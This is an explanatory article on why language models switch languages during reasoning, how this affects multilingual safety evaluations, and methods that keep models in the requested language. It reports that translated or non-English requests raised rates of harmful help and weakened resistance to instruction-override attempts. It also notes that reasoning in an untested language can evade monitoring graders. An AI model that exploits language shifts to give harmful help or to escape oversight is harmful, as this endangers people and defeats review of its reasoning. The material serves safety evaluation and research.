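Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem in Ukrainian and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. It reasons in Ukrainian 12 times and gets three right. It reasons in English four times and also gets three right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. On average the English attempts have an advantage of 0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26, so training makes English reasoning more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language. The next round will contain more English attempts,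 which strengthens the effect.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model's score on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two.

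*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) followed the process in small models, training them on grade-school maths problems in five languages. The table shows results for the two lower-resource languages. The last two columns give the share of words in the target language, mostly in the reasoning.

| Model and language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Target-language words before (%) | Target-language words after (%) |
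|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |

In the first run, the reasoning switched from Ukrainian to English between training steps 100 and 250, just as accuracy jumped. The researchers conclude that models gain accuracy by moving to English. Qwen's results fit this conclusion well, because it gained 31.7 points in Thai, where it switched, and 4.9 in Ukrainian, where it didn't. Llama's results fit less well, because it gained 16.3 points in Thai while staying mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained by switching away from Ukrainian.

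Llama and Qwen both kept at least 92% of their words in the target language when the problems were in Chinese or Japanese. OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, switched to English in all five languages. The amount of training text in a language therefore seems to matter, but it can't explain why Llama switched out of Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. Since switching reinforces itself during training, a few early attempts in English that happened to succeed might be enough to decide the outcome.

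Training on harder problems made switching more likely. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps of training on the grade-school problems, but only 14.5% on the same test when harder problems were added to the training set. Its accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, though some of that gain probably came from training on difficult problems.

### Rewarding the right language

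DeepSeek's remedy in its next model, DeepSeek-R1, was a language-consistency reward:

language reward = number of target-language words in the reasoning / total number of words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added the share of reasoning written in the target language to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct attempt earns 2 when all its reasoning is in the target language and 1.5 when half of it is. But a wrong answer reached entirely in the target language earns 1, the same as a correct answer reached entirely in another language, so the reward can push the model to give up some accuracy for consistency. DeepSeek reports that the loss was slight, with maths scores holding up and coding scores falling a little on a smaller test model. The company accepted this because people found the reasoning easier to read.

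Rewarding a model for keeping to one language may reduce accuracy more when the model knows that language less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* added a similar reward to Llama's Ukrainian training. The reasoning stayed in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose noticeably less than without the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had been mixing two languages that it knew well, so keeping to one of them may have had little effect on its accuracy.

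The researchers also trained Llama with its sampling temperature lowered from 1 to 0.8, so that it tried fewer unlikely continuations. Its reasoning then stayed 81.2% Ukrainian, which supports the idea that the switch begins with English attempts that happen to succeed. Accuracy on the difficult problems was 37.4%, compared with 47.6% for the version that had switched to English. Staying in Ukrainian doesn't explain all of that gap, because a lower temperature also makes a model try fewer ways of solving a problem.

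Adding other languages to the training data worked less well than it had in instruction tuning. With Korean problems added to the Ukrainian ones, Llama still reasoned in English. With Korean, Chinese and English added, 79.6% of its words were Ukrainian, but its accuracy on the grade-school problems was 63.5% instead of 70.9%.

### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

If mixing languages helps a model think, a consistency reward discourages something useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested whether mixing helps QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model that often mixes Chinese and English. The researchers gave it problems in Chinese and let it write only in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of difficult maths problems, but it did better on fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam.

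The researchers think the model was better at the exam questions in Chinese but switched to English out of habit. They also trained a small classifier to decide when the model should switch, and this improved the model's results on all the datasets they tried. The benefit of switching therefore seems to depend on when the model does it, and reinforcement learning had not trained it to switch at the right times.

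Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 examples of reasoning from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. When the reasoning mixed languages, the dominant language was usually English, but it was often Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, Hindi or Thai. Models frequently switched to translate part of the prompt into a language with more training data, or to quote the prompt in its original language.

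They then analysed 80,532 answers from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when a model reasoned mainly in English as when it reasoned mainly in the language of the prompt. For a question that a model would otherwise get right half the time, that means getting it right about 61% of the time. Answers were also more likely to be correct when the switched words had the right meaning, and less likely to be correct when the model switched often.

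These results are correlations. The analysis adjusts for the model, the language and the difficulty of the question, but models might switch more often because an attempt is already going wrong. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence of cause. Training models to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no examples of reasoning, raised their accuracy in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba by an average of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). Training them on examples of mixed-language reasoning hardly changed how they switched. In these languages, an accurate translation of the question may help more than the mixing itself.

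### Who can read the reasoning?

Developers and researchers read a model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer, and they use software to do the same at scale. DeepSeek's safety grader, for example, scores the reasoning together with the final answer. Such a grader may work well in English but badly in Thai, and a model that switches languages can produce reasoning in a language the grader was never tested on. Given Lin and Jurgens' results, a company that tested its software on Arabic and English reasoning might find that its model often reasons in Chinese when prompted in Arabic.

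A switch can also make reasoning easier to check. If a model switches from Ukrainian to English, a reviewer who knows only English can follow the reasoning, while a Ukrainian student who wanted to see the steps may not be able to. The consistency reward helps the student by encouraging the model to stay in Ukrainian, but the reviewer may then need software that works in Ukrainian.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model reasons internally and then writes a short explanation in the user's language. That would suit the student, but a reviewer looking for unsafe behavior would be worse off because they would have no written reasoning to check the explanation against.

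## Does the language of an answer change how safe it is?

In an experiment published in October 2026, researchers sent four commercial models the same harmful requests in English and varied only the language they told the models to answer in. The models gave harmful help more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The average rate barely changed in Igbo and Swahili.

Most multilingual safety tests can't show whether the language of an answer affects its safety, because they change the language of the prompt too. Researchers translate harmful English requests into a language such as Hindi and compare how often a model complies with each version. The model usually answers Hindi prompts in Hindi. If it complies more often in Hindi, it may have failed to recognize harmful requests in Hindi, or it may have recognized them but been less likely to refuse when writing in Hindi. Only the second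 problem matters when a model switches language unasked, because the prompt isn't in the new language. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian.

### A joint government test

AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a large test of the usual kind. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the results in January 2026, about a year after the testing, in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but reported the results as "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which was which.

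The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Native speakers checked translations into nine languages, though some languages had only part of the set. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, then people who knew the language judged it again, and their judgment was final.

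On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Answers in other languages generally scored slightly worse than those in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15%. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. On privacy, English answers scored worse than those in other languages, by up to 14 points for Model B.

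The ten languages in these scores are those of the prompts, and many of the answers were in a different language. The Japanese team found that 62% of the outputs on one set of Japanese prompts were in English. One of the two models answered in English more than 75% of the time for Telugu prompts, 50% for Cantonese and 35% for Farsi. Most of its other answers to Cantonese prompts were in Mandarin, so almost none of the answers behind its Cantonese score were in Cantonese.

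Two Telugu examples suggest that the language of the prompt can affect safety by itself. Both models refused one harmful request when it was written in English. When it was written in Telugu, both replied in English, and one gave step-by-step help. With another request, one model was too accommodating when the prompt was in English, but both refused the Telugu version, again replying in English. Since all of these answers were in English, the language of the answer can't explain the differences. They might be due to chance, because the institutes based the results on a single run per language.

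### Changing one language at a time

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated the languages. They gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page containing relevant material. The model first decided whether to open the page. If it did, it then wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

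The researchers tested four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), two mid-sized open models (27 and 31 billion) and four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1).

The ten models opened the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and, on average, 67.4% of those in six other languages. The closed models opened about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

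Translation may explain part of this, since it changes the wording as well as the language. The researchers also tested the closed models on requests that had been translated and then put back into English. With requests that had gone through Chinese, the models opened 45.6% of pages, slightly more than the 44.0% for the Chinese versions, so rewording alone could explain the small rise in Chinese. The figure for requests that had gone through Igbo was only 50.0%, so rewording can't explain most of the rise in Igbo.

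Once they had opened a page, the closed models also gave harmful answers more often when requests were translated. On matched requests, the share of harmful answers rose by 22.2 percentage points in Chinese, 19.4 in Hindi, 39.1 in Igbo and 29.0 in Swahili. But most of the answers had changed language too, and only 5.8% of those to Chinese and Hindi requests were in English.

Next, the researchers translated only the page and kept the request in English. The closed models still answered in English about 96% of the time, and their share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.1 points.

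Finally, they kept the English request and the translated page fixed, and told the model to answer only in English or only in the page's language. Among requests that produced a scored answer under both instructions, the closed models' share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% with the English instruction to 57.4% with the other. The table splits this result by language and adds the open models.

| Models | Page language | Matched pairs | Harmful, English required (%) | Harmful, page language required (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
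|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Chinese, Hindi | 757 | 51.9 | 64.2 | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
| Closed | Igbo, Swahili | 691 | 48.5 | 49.9 | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Mid-sized open | Chinese, Hindi | 320 | 53.8 | 66.3 | +12.5 (7.1 to 17.9) |
| Mid-sized open | Igbo, Swahili | 260 | 60.0 | 59.2 | −0.8 (−4.7 to 3.1) |
| Small open | Chinese, Hindi | 548 | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 (−5.2 to 1.6) |
| Small open | Igbo, Swahili | 543 | 78.6 | 65.4 | −13.3 (−18.0 to −8.4) |

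Some of these averages depend heavily on one model. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers was 21.7 points lower in Swahili than in English. Without GPT-4.1, the closed models' rise in Igbo and Swahili is 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.3), so we can't conclude that the answer's language doesn't matter for those models in these languages. Most of the mid-sized models' rise comes from Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese. The small models' drop in Igbo and Swahili disappears without Qwen-2.5-3B.

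We can roughly compare these changes with the effect of translating the request. In Chinese and Hindi, translating the request raised the closed models' share of harmful answers by about 21 points, and requiring an answer in the other language raised it by 12. The answer's language might therefore account for more than half of the combined effect. In Igbo and Swahili, the increases were about 34 points and 1 point, so nearly all of the effect seems to come from the request. The two experiments used different pages and different sets of requests, so these proportions could easily be wrong.

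Weaker refusal explains only part of the rise in harmful answers. When the closed models had to answer in the page's language, the share of refusals fell by 7.8 percentage points in Chinese and 9.9 in Hindi, but rose in Igbo and Swahili. Lost refusals account for 36 of the net increase of 103 harmful answers across the four languages. Another 36 come from cases where the model declined to answer in English because of difficulty with the language, but gave a full and harmful answer in the page's language. About a third of the rise is therefore a side effect of combining a foreign-language page with an English answer.

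### How much weight can the result bear?

The models received the instruction about the answer's language before opening the page, and it seems to have affected whether they opened it. The closed models produced 1,914 scored answers when told to use English and 1,602 when told to use the page's language. The rise from 50.3% to 57.4% covers the 1,448 cases with a scored answer under both instructions, so it leaves out requests where the instruction changed whether the model gave a scored answer.

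Including every scored answer gives a misleadingly large rise, from 43.5% to 57.4%, because the requests that dropped out were mostly ones the models had answered harmlessly in English. Counting harmful answers is more useful. Multiplying the rates by the number of answers gives about 830 harmful answers when the models had to use English and 920 when they had to use the page's language, an increase of about a tenth even though the models answered fewer requests.

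The scores also depend on the judge. One native speaker per language checked a sample of 400 answers, and GPT-4o's scores matched theirs exactly on 85% of the answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speaker checked its scores in Igbo or Swahili. To see whether GPT-4o was harsher on other languages, the researchers translated the closed models' non-English answers into English and had it score them again. The rise fell from 7.1 points to 6.0 (3.5 to 8.7). When GPT-5.5 scored the original answers, the rise was 5.4 points.

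That supports the direction of the change well, but both judges come from OpenAI, which also made one of the tested models. A Gemini model scored some of the Igbo and Swahili answers and rated fewer of them harmful. It didn't score the matching English-required answers, so its ratings can't show whether the rise is real.

The four closed models date from 2025, and their makers have released newer generations since, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

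The main limitation for this report is that the models were told which language to use. A model that drifts into Chinese unasked may behave differently from one told to write Chinese. Most of the agents' unrequested switches in *BabelArena* also went into English, the opposite direction from this experiment. To test switches into English, researchers could give models the same Hindi requests and require an answer in Hindi or in English.

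### When a Hindi score is partly an English score

In the first part of the experiment, where Nawal and colleagues translated the request and left the answer's language open, the small open models often replied in English. They did so in 54.5% of answers to Chinese and Hindi requests and 71.0% of answers to Igbo and Swahili ones. In Lao the figure was 89.3%. (The Igbo figure may be too high, because the language identifier had no data on Igbo.)

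A harm rate that mixes the two kinds of answer is an average:

overall rate = s × (rate in English answers) + (1 − s) × (rate in Hindi answers)

As an invented example, suppose that s, the share of answers in English, is 60% for a set of Hindi requests, that the other answers are in Hindi, and that half of all the answers are harmful. If 60% of the English answers are harmful, then 35% of the Hindi ones must be. If 40% of the English answers are harmful, the Hindi rate is 65%. The reported score is 50% in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the model is safer in English or in Hindi. Reporting the two rates separately would solve this, and would take little extra work once the language of each answer has been identified.

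The effect can be nearly total, as with gpt-oss-20b, whose German safety score in the RefusEU tests describes English refusals.

Even small models can stay in the prompt's language consistently enough for safety scores to reflect that language. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. Both models answered at least 94.6% of the safety prompts in the language of the prompt. Llama refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Nearly all the Turkish prompts got Turkish answers, so the lower figure does reflect Llama's behavior in Turkish. Qwen refused about as many unsafe prompts in most languages as in English, but it wrongly refused 13.0% to 23.7% of harmless prompts in the other languages, compared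 with 6.4% in English.

Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the four small models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Those models may have used so much English because of the text surrounding the prompt. Nawal and colleagues added instructions, a tool description and a web page, all in English, while Al Sahili and colleagues gave each model only the translated prompt, except in maths. An agent in real use usually has a lot of English in its context too, so a test with bare prompts may underestimate how often it would answer in English.

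### Harmless answers that are not refusals

A judge that looks only for harm gives the same label to a refusal, a misunderstanding and gibberish. In the joint government test, the Telugu annotator noted that many answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The annotators eventually added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort answers that GPT-4o had scored as harmless into four groups. Refusals reject the task or offer a safe alternative. Language deflections decline the task because of the language of the page or the answer. Unusable answers are too general to act on, misunderstand the task or make no sense. The last group contains answers that GPT-5.4-mini classified as at least partly harmful after all. The table shows the results, in percent, for models told to answer in the page's language.

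| Models and language | Refusal | Language deflection | Unusable | Partly or fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small open, Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| Small open, Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Small open, Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Closed, Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Closed, Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
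| Closed, Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Closed, Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

When the closed models gave a harmless answer, it was usually a refusal. For the small models in Chinese and Hindi together, only 40.0% of harmless answers were refusals, while 51.5% were deflections or unusable. Some of the general answers may have been deliberate attempts to withhold help. If we don't count those as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%, which is still about a third of the answers that a simple harm score would count as safe.

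No person checked GPT-5.4-mini's harmfulness labels, which sometimes differed from GPT-4o's. The difference was largest for Gemma-4-31B. Across the seven request languages, GPT-5.4-mini labelled 26.3% of that model's answers that GPT-4o had labelled harmless as at least partly harmful.

When requests were translated from English into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the small models' average harm rate fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but they didn't refuse more often. Their refusal rate was 25.7% in English and 24.1% in the other four languages, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

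To check whether the models understood the requests, the researchers asked them to summarize each one in English. The small models understood 99.2% of the English requests and 10.0% of the Igbo ones. When requests to reproduce copyrighted text were excluded, translation into the four lower-resource languages left the small models' harm rate about level on requests they had understood (67.9% in English, 71.0% in translation) and lowered it on those they had not (from 63.8% to 53.7%). This is only a correlation, because the summaries and answers came from separate runs, but it suggests that failing to understand protected the models. A more capable model would lose that protection. The closed models understood 73.5% of the Igbo requests and gave more harmful answers in Igbo than in English.

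Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call this "incidental non-assistance" in *AFRIGUARD*. They wrote safety prompts set in African countries, translated them into ten African languages, and had a judge score each answer separately on how well it handled the risk and how well it was written. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
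|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

This scoring makes the weak models look much less safe in African languages, whereas a harm rate can make them look safer. The prompt and the answer probably changed language together, so the table can't show which change caused the drop. At least one recent leading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost only 2.1 points on safety, though its writing score fell by 12.8.

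### Cut-off answers and judges that miss harm

Tests limit the length of a model's answers, which can cut off more answers in some languages than in others. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, and this rate varied by 6.8 percentage points between language versions of the prompts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate fell to 0.8%, with no detectable difference between versions. Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed limits cut off more non-English answers than English ones, as we would expect if the same content takes more tokens in other languages.

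Cutting an answer off at a length limit can bias its safety score in either direction. An answer that stops before the harmful part looks safe, while one that stops before a warning looks more harmful than the full answer would. Using different limits for different languages creates a similar problem. Nawal and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B a limit of 1,500 tokens in English and 3,000 in Lao, and found harm rates of 77.2% in English and 85.6% in Lao. The longer limit might explain some of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the model's harm rate in Haitian Creole was 75.8% with the same 3,000-token limit.

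Judge models also make mistakes, and the joint government test shows that their error rate can vary by language. The judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Vij and colleagues give the full counts for the set of Japanese prompts where so many outputs were in English. People found 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, and the judge had passed 59 of those. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. The annotators could see the judge's verdict when they gave their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the real error rate could be higher.

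The most common reason for disagreement across languages was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The judge often treated the warning as enough. In Farsi it also missed refusals unless they came at the start. This is a serious weakness, since the models tended to explain themselves before refusing in that language, perhaps because a blunt refusal seems rude.

A judge's errors are hard to tell from a translator's. In a sample of 169 Igbo answers, GPT-4o rated 47.9% harmful in the original and 57.4% after software translated them into English. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the Igbo, or the translation may have made the answers sound worse. When GPT-4.1 translated the closed models' matched answers, the labels for the originals and the translations agreed about 95% of the time in every language, which suggests that the software caused at least part of the difference.

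The gap in accuracy between languages isn't always large. The judge that Al Sahili and colleagues used sorted English prompts into harmful and harmless with 88.7% accuracy, and translated prompts with 85.2% to 88.4%. Judging answers is probably harder than judging prompts, though, because the judge has to decide whether an answer gives real help.

Judge models recognize refusals slightly more reliably than unsafe help. Zhou and colleagues had two people label 185 answers to prompts that used English, Chinese and Spanish, and compared the agreed labels with those of two judge models. The judges matched the agreed labels on whether the answer was a refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on whether it gave unsafe help in 178 and 177. A test that counted only refusals would have fewer judging errors, but a garbled Igbo answer and a harmful one would both count as non-refusals.

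## What keeps a model in the requested language, and at what cost?

Naming the language in the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it prevents most answers written entirely in the wrong language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* reports a test in which Llama 3 8B summarized news articles. With Arabic prompts, naming the language cut the share of summaries in the wrong language from 98.3% to 5.6%. With Korean prompts, the share fell from 99.6% to 27.3%, which is still too high for a product. Other remedies change how the model picks tokens, retrain it, or check the answer afterwards. Several of them also make it harder for the model to use a foreign word where it should.

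### Wording the prompt

A model is more likely to reply in the requested language if the prompt names it in a separate sentence, such as "Reply in French", instead of inside the task description. The difference was large for Command R but smaller for stronger models. Marchisio and colleagues measured a line-level pass rate of 90.3% for Command R+ when the language was part of the task, 94.4% when a separate instruction came first, and 95.2% when it came last. GPT-4's rates were 91.7%, 93.0% and 95.0%, respectively.

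The language of the surrounding instructions matters more. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B maths problems in English, French and Japanese. The model answered in the problem's language 65.6% of the time when the instructions were also in that language, but only 6.8% of the time when they were in English. On reading questions, the rate fell from 81.1% to 11.0%. Translating the instructions can lower accuracy, though. The model got 60.5% of general knowledge questions right with English instructions and 51.8% with translated ones, but it did better in maths with translated instructions.

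An example in the prompt can make a model more or less likely to stay in the requested language. Marchisio and colleagues gave Command R an example question and answer before the real prompt, with the example always in a language other than the target. The table shows line-level pass rates in percent.

| Version of Command R | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 |
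| Base model, question-and-answer format | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Base model, one example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Base model, five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Finished model | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Finished model, one example | 68.3 | 82.9 |

The base model often translated a prompt instead of answering it, so the examples helped mainly by showing that it should answer. The finished model already did this without examples. Adding one raised its cross-lingual score by about 15 points but cut its monolingual score by 30. The researchers had inserted the example as an earlier exchange in the conversation, so the user appeared to have just changed languages. An example in the user's own language might avoid the drop, but they didn't test one. An operator who added a foreign-language example to every prompt would do more harm than good, because most people write in the language they want back.

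Prompts do little to prevent stray characters. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to translation prompts. It defined language confusion and included an example that corrected a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard". With the warning, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### Temperature and beam search

Lowering the temperature, by contrast, reduces stray words in the wrong language but does almost nothing about whole lines in the wrong language. These are Command R's pass rates in percent. The word-level columns cover six languages in non-Latin scripts.

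| Temperature | Words, monolingual | Words, cross-lingual | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 96.8 | 64.0 |

(The text of the paper gives 83.5% for monolingual words at a temperature of 1, but the scores for the six languages average 86.5%.)

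Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature comes from going down to 0.7. Even at 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, about 32% of cross-lingual answers had a line in the wrong language. Shrinking the nucleus, the set of likely tokens the model samples from, from 75% to 10% of the probability raised the monolingual word score by only 1.1 points. Both changes make answers less varied.

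Beam search extends several partial answers at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. With ten beams instead of one, Command R's monolingual word-level rate rose from 97.8% to 99.0%, but its cross-lingual line-level rate fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. The line-level rate fell most in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Japanese and Turkish. Using ten beams also takes far more computation than using one.

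Marchisio and colleagues conclude that beam search beats nucleus sampling on cross-lingual prompts, but their best beam score, 74.1%, came from a single beam, which means taking the top token each time. Their test at temperature 0 should be the same procedure, yet it scored 68.1%. This unexplained six-point gap makes their comparison of beam search and nucleus sampling weak evidence. The decline in score from one beam to ten is better evidence, and it is a reason not to use beam search to keep a model in the requested language.

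### Boosting the right tokens

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* changes the scores directly. Before each draw, the software adds a constant α to the score of every token in the target language's script, and to numbers, punctuation and the token that ends the answer. If "odds" means the total probability of the boosted tokens divided by that of all the others, then:

odds after boosting = e^α × odds before boosting

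As an invented example, suppose wrong-script tokens hold 40% of the probability at some position, so the odds of an Arabic token are 1.5 to 1. With α = 3, the odds rise to about 30 to 1, and the wrong-script tokens' share falls to 3.2%. The boost is the same for every Arabic token, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change.

The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's summaries that a language identifier classified as being in the wrong language. The last column gives results for a version of the model that other developers had trained on multilingual conversations.

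| Language | Not named in prompt | Named in prompt | Boosted | Multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Chinese | 98.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Thai | 99.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Korean | 99.6 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| French | 40.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Korean remains a problem, and the paper doesn't explain why. In French, boosting added nothing to naming the language. This is to be expected, because the method sorts tokens by script and so boosts English words along with French ones. With boosting, the summaries overlapped with human-written ones about as much as before, or slightly more, and the model ran at the same speed.

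A constant boost also makes English terms that belong in an Arabic text less likely. An adaptive version therefore adds α only when the best target-script token and the best other token have similar probabilities. When an English word has nearly all the probability, this version adds no boost, which preserves terms like "iPhone" but also lets wrong English words through. The adaptive version did about as well on these summaries but was 27% slower.

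### Adding a language vector

Another approach changes the hidden state from which the model computes the scores. Yunfan and colleagues presented one such method at the 2025 COLING conference. It finds a direction in the hidden state that tracks the language of the text, called a language vector, and shifts the hidden state along it while the model writes.

One way to find a vector is to run the same sentences through the model in many languages. Averaging the hidden states for the Korean versions and subtracting the average for all languages cancels most of what the sentences are about and leaves what is particular to Korean. The simplest shift is then:

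h′ = h + λ(v_target − v_source)

Here h is the hidden state, the two v's are the vectors of the wanted and unwanted languages, and λ sets the strength of the push.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, derived steering vectors from parallel text of this kind and tested both a fixed shift and a learned one. They report less language confusion across 18 languages and three benchmarks, on both monolingual and cross-lingual prompts, without the loss of task performance seen with earlier steering methods.

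The strength of the shift is hard to set. A weak shift can raise the scores of Korean tokens without giving any of them the highest score, and a strong one can disrupt what the model would otherwise write. A fixed shift also acts at every position, including those where a Korean answer needs an English name or a line of code, so its effect on legitimate code-switching is worth testing separately.

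### The Language Confusion Gate

Zhang and colleagues built a filter that intervenes only when the model is about to switch languages. The filter is a small network that reads the model's hidden state at each step and predicts which scripts the next token may use.

The researchers sort the vocabulary into four families of tokens: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. Some tokens hold only the first bytes of a character. A program works out the range of characters those bytes could begin, and puts the token in the Chinese and Japanese family if the range overlaps with those scripts. If the program can't determine this, it puts the token in the symbols family.

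**Training targets.** No person labels anything. At each position in the training text, the software divides every token's score by the length of its vector, which removes the advantage of languages with long vectors. It then keeps the top candidates by these adjusted scores. If S is that set of candidates, the target for family i is:

yᵢ = 1 if S contains a token from family i, otherwise 0

The gate learns to predict these four yes-or-no values from the hidden state, while the language model stays frozen. The training set had about 78,000 samples in over 200 languages, and training for the largest model took 12 hours on two processors.

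A conference poster by Zhang and colleagues shows why the adjustment matters. Partway through a Hebrew translation, Qwen3-8B gave a Chinese word for "more" a probability of 26.2% and the most likely Hebrew token 20.4%. The Chinese token's vector was 1.64 long and the Hebrew token's was 1.07. After dividing by vector length, the Hebrew token's probability was 43.8% and no Chinese token remained in the top ten, so the gate was trained to treat Chinese as the wrong language at that point.

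When the model is answering a user, the gate masks tokens from forbidden families by setting their probability to zero. It does this only if at least one of those tokens could be drawn under the current settings. In a Thai sentence on the poster, two Chinese characters had a combined probability of 27.3% before the gate removed them.

There are three exceptions:

- The gate never masks symbols or the "everything else" family.
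- It does nothing if the model's likeliest candidates include no token from a permitted family.
- It always permits the family of the previous token, ignoring symbols.

The table gives the percentage of translations with wrong-script characters, before and after.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, before | After | Latin, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
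| Llama3.1-8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The researchers call this an order-of-magnitude reduction, which is right for Qwen3-30B but not for Latin letters in Llama's or Gemma's translations. Translation quality didn't fall. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose or fell by less than a point, and the share of coding problems Qwen3-30B solved on the first try fell from 80.6% to 79.4%. According to the poster, the gate adds about 0.4% overhead to each step, and Alibaba already uses it in its production system for Qwen. Someone who downloads a Qwen model and runs it without the gate should therefore expect more stray characters than a user of Alibaba's service.

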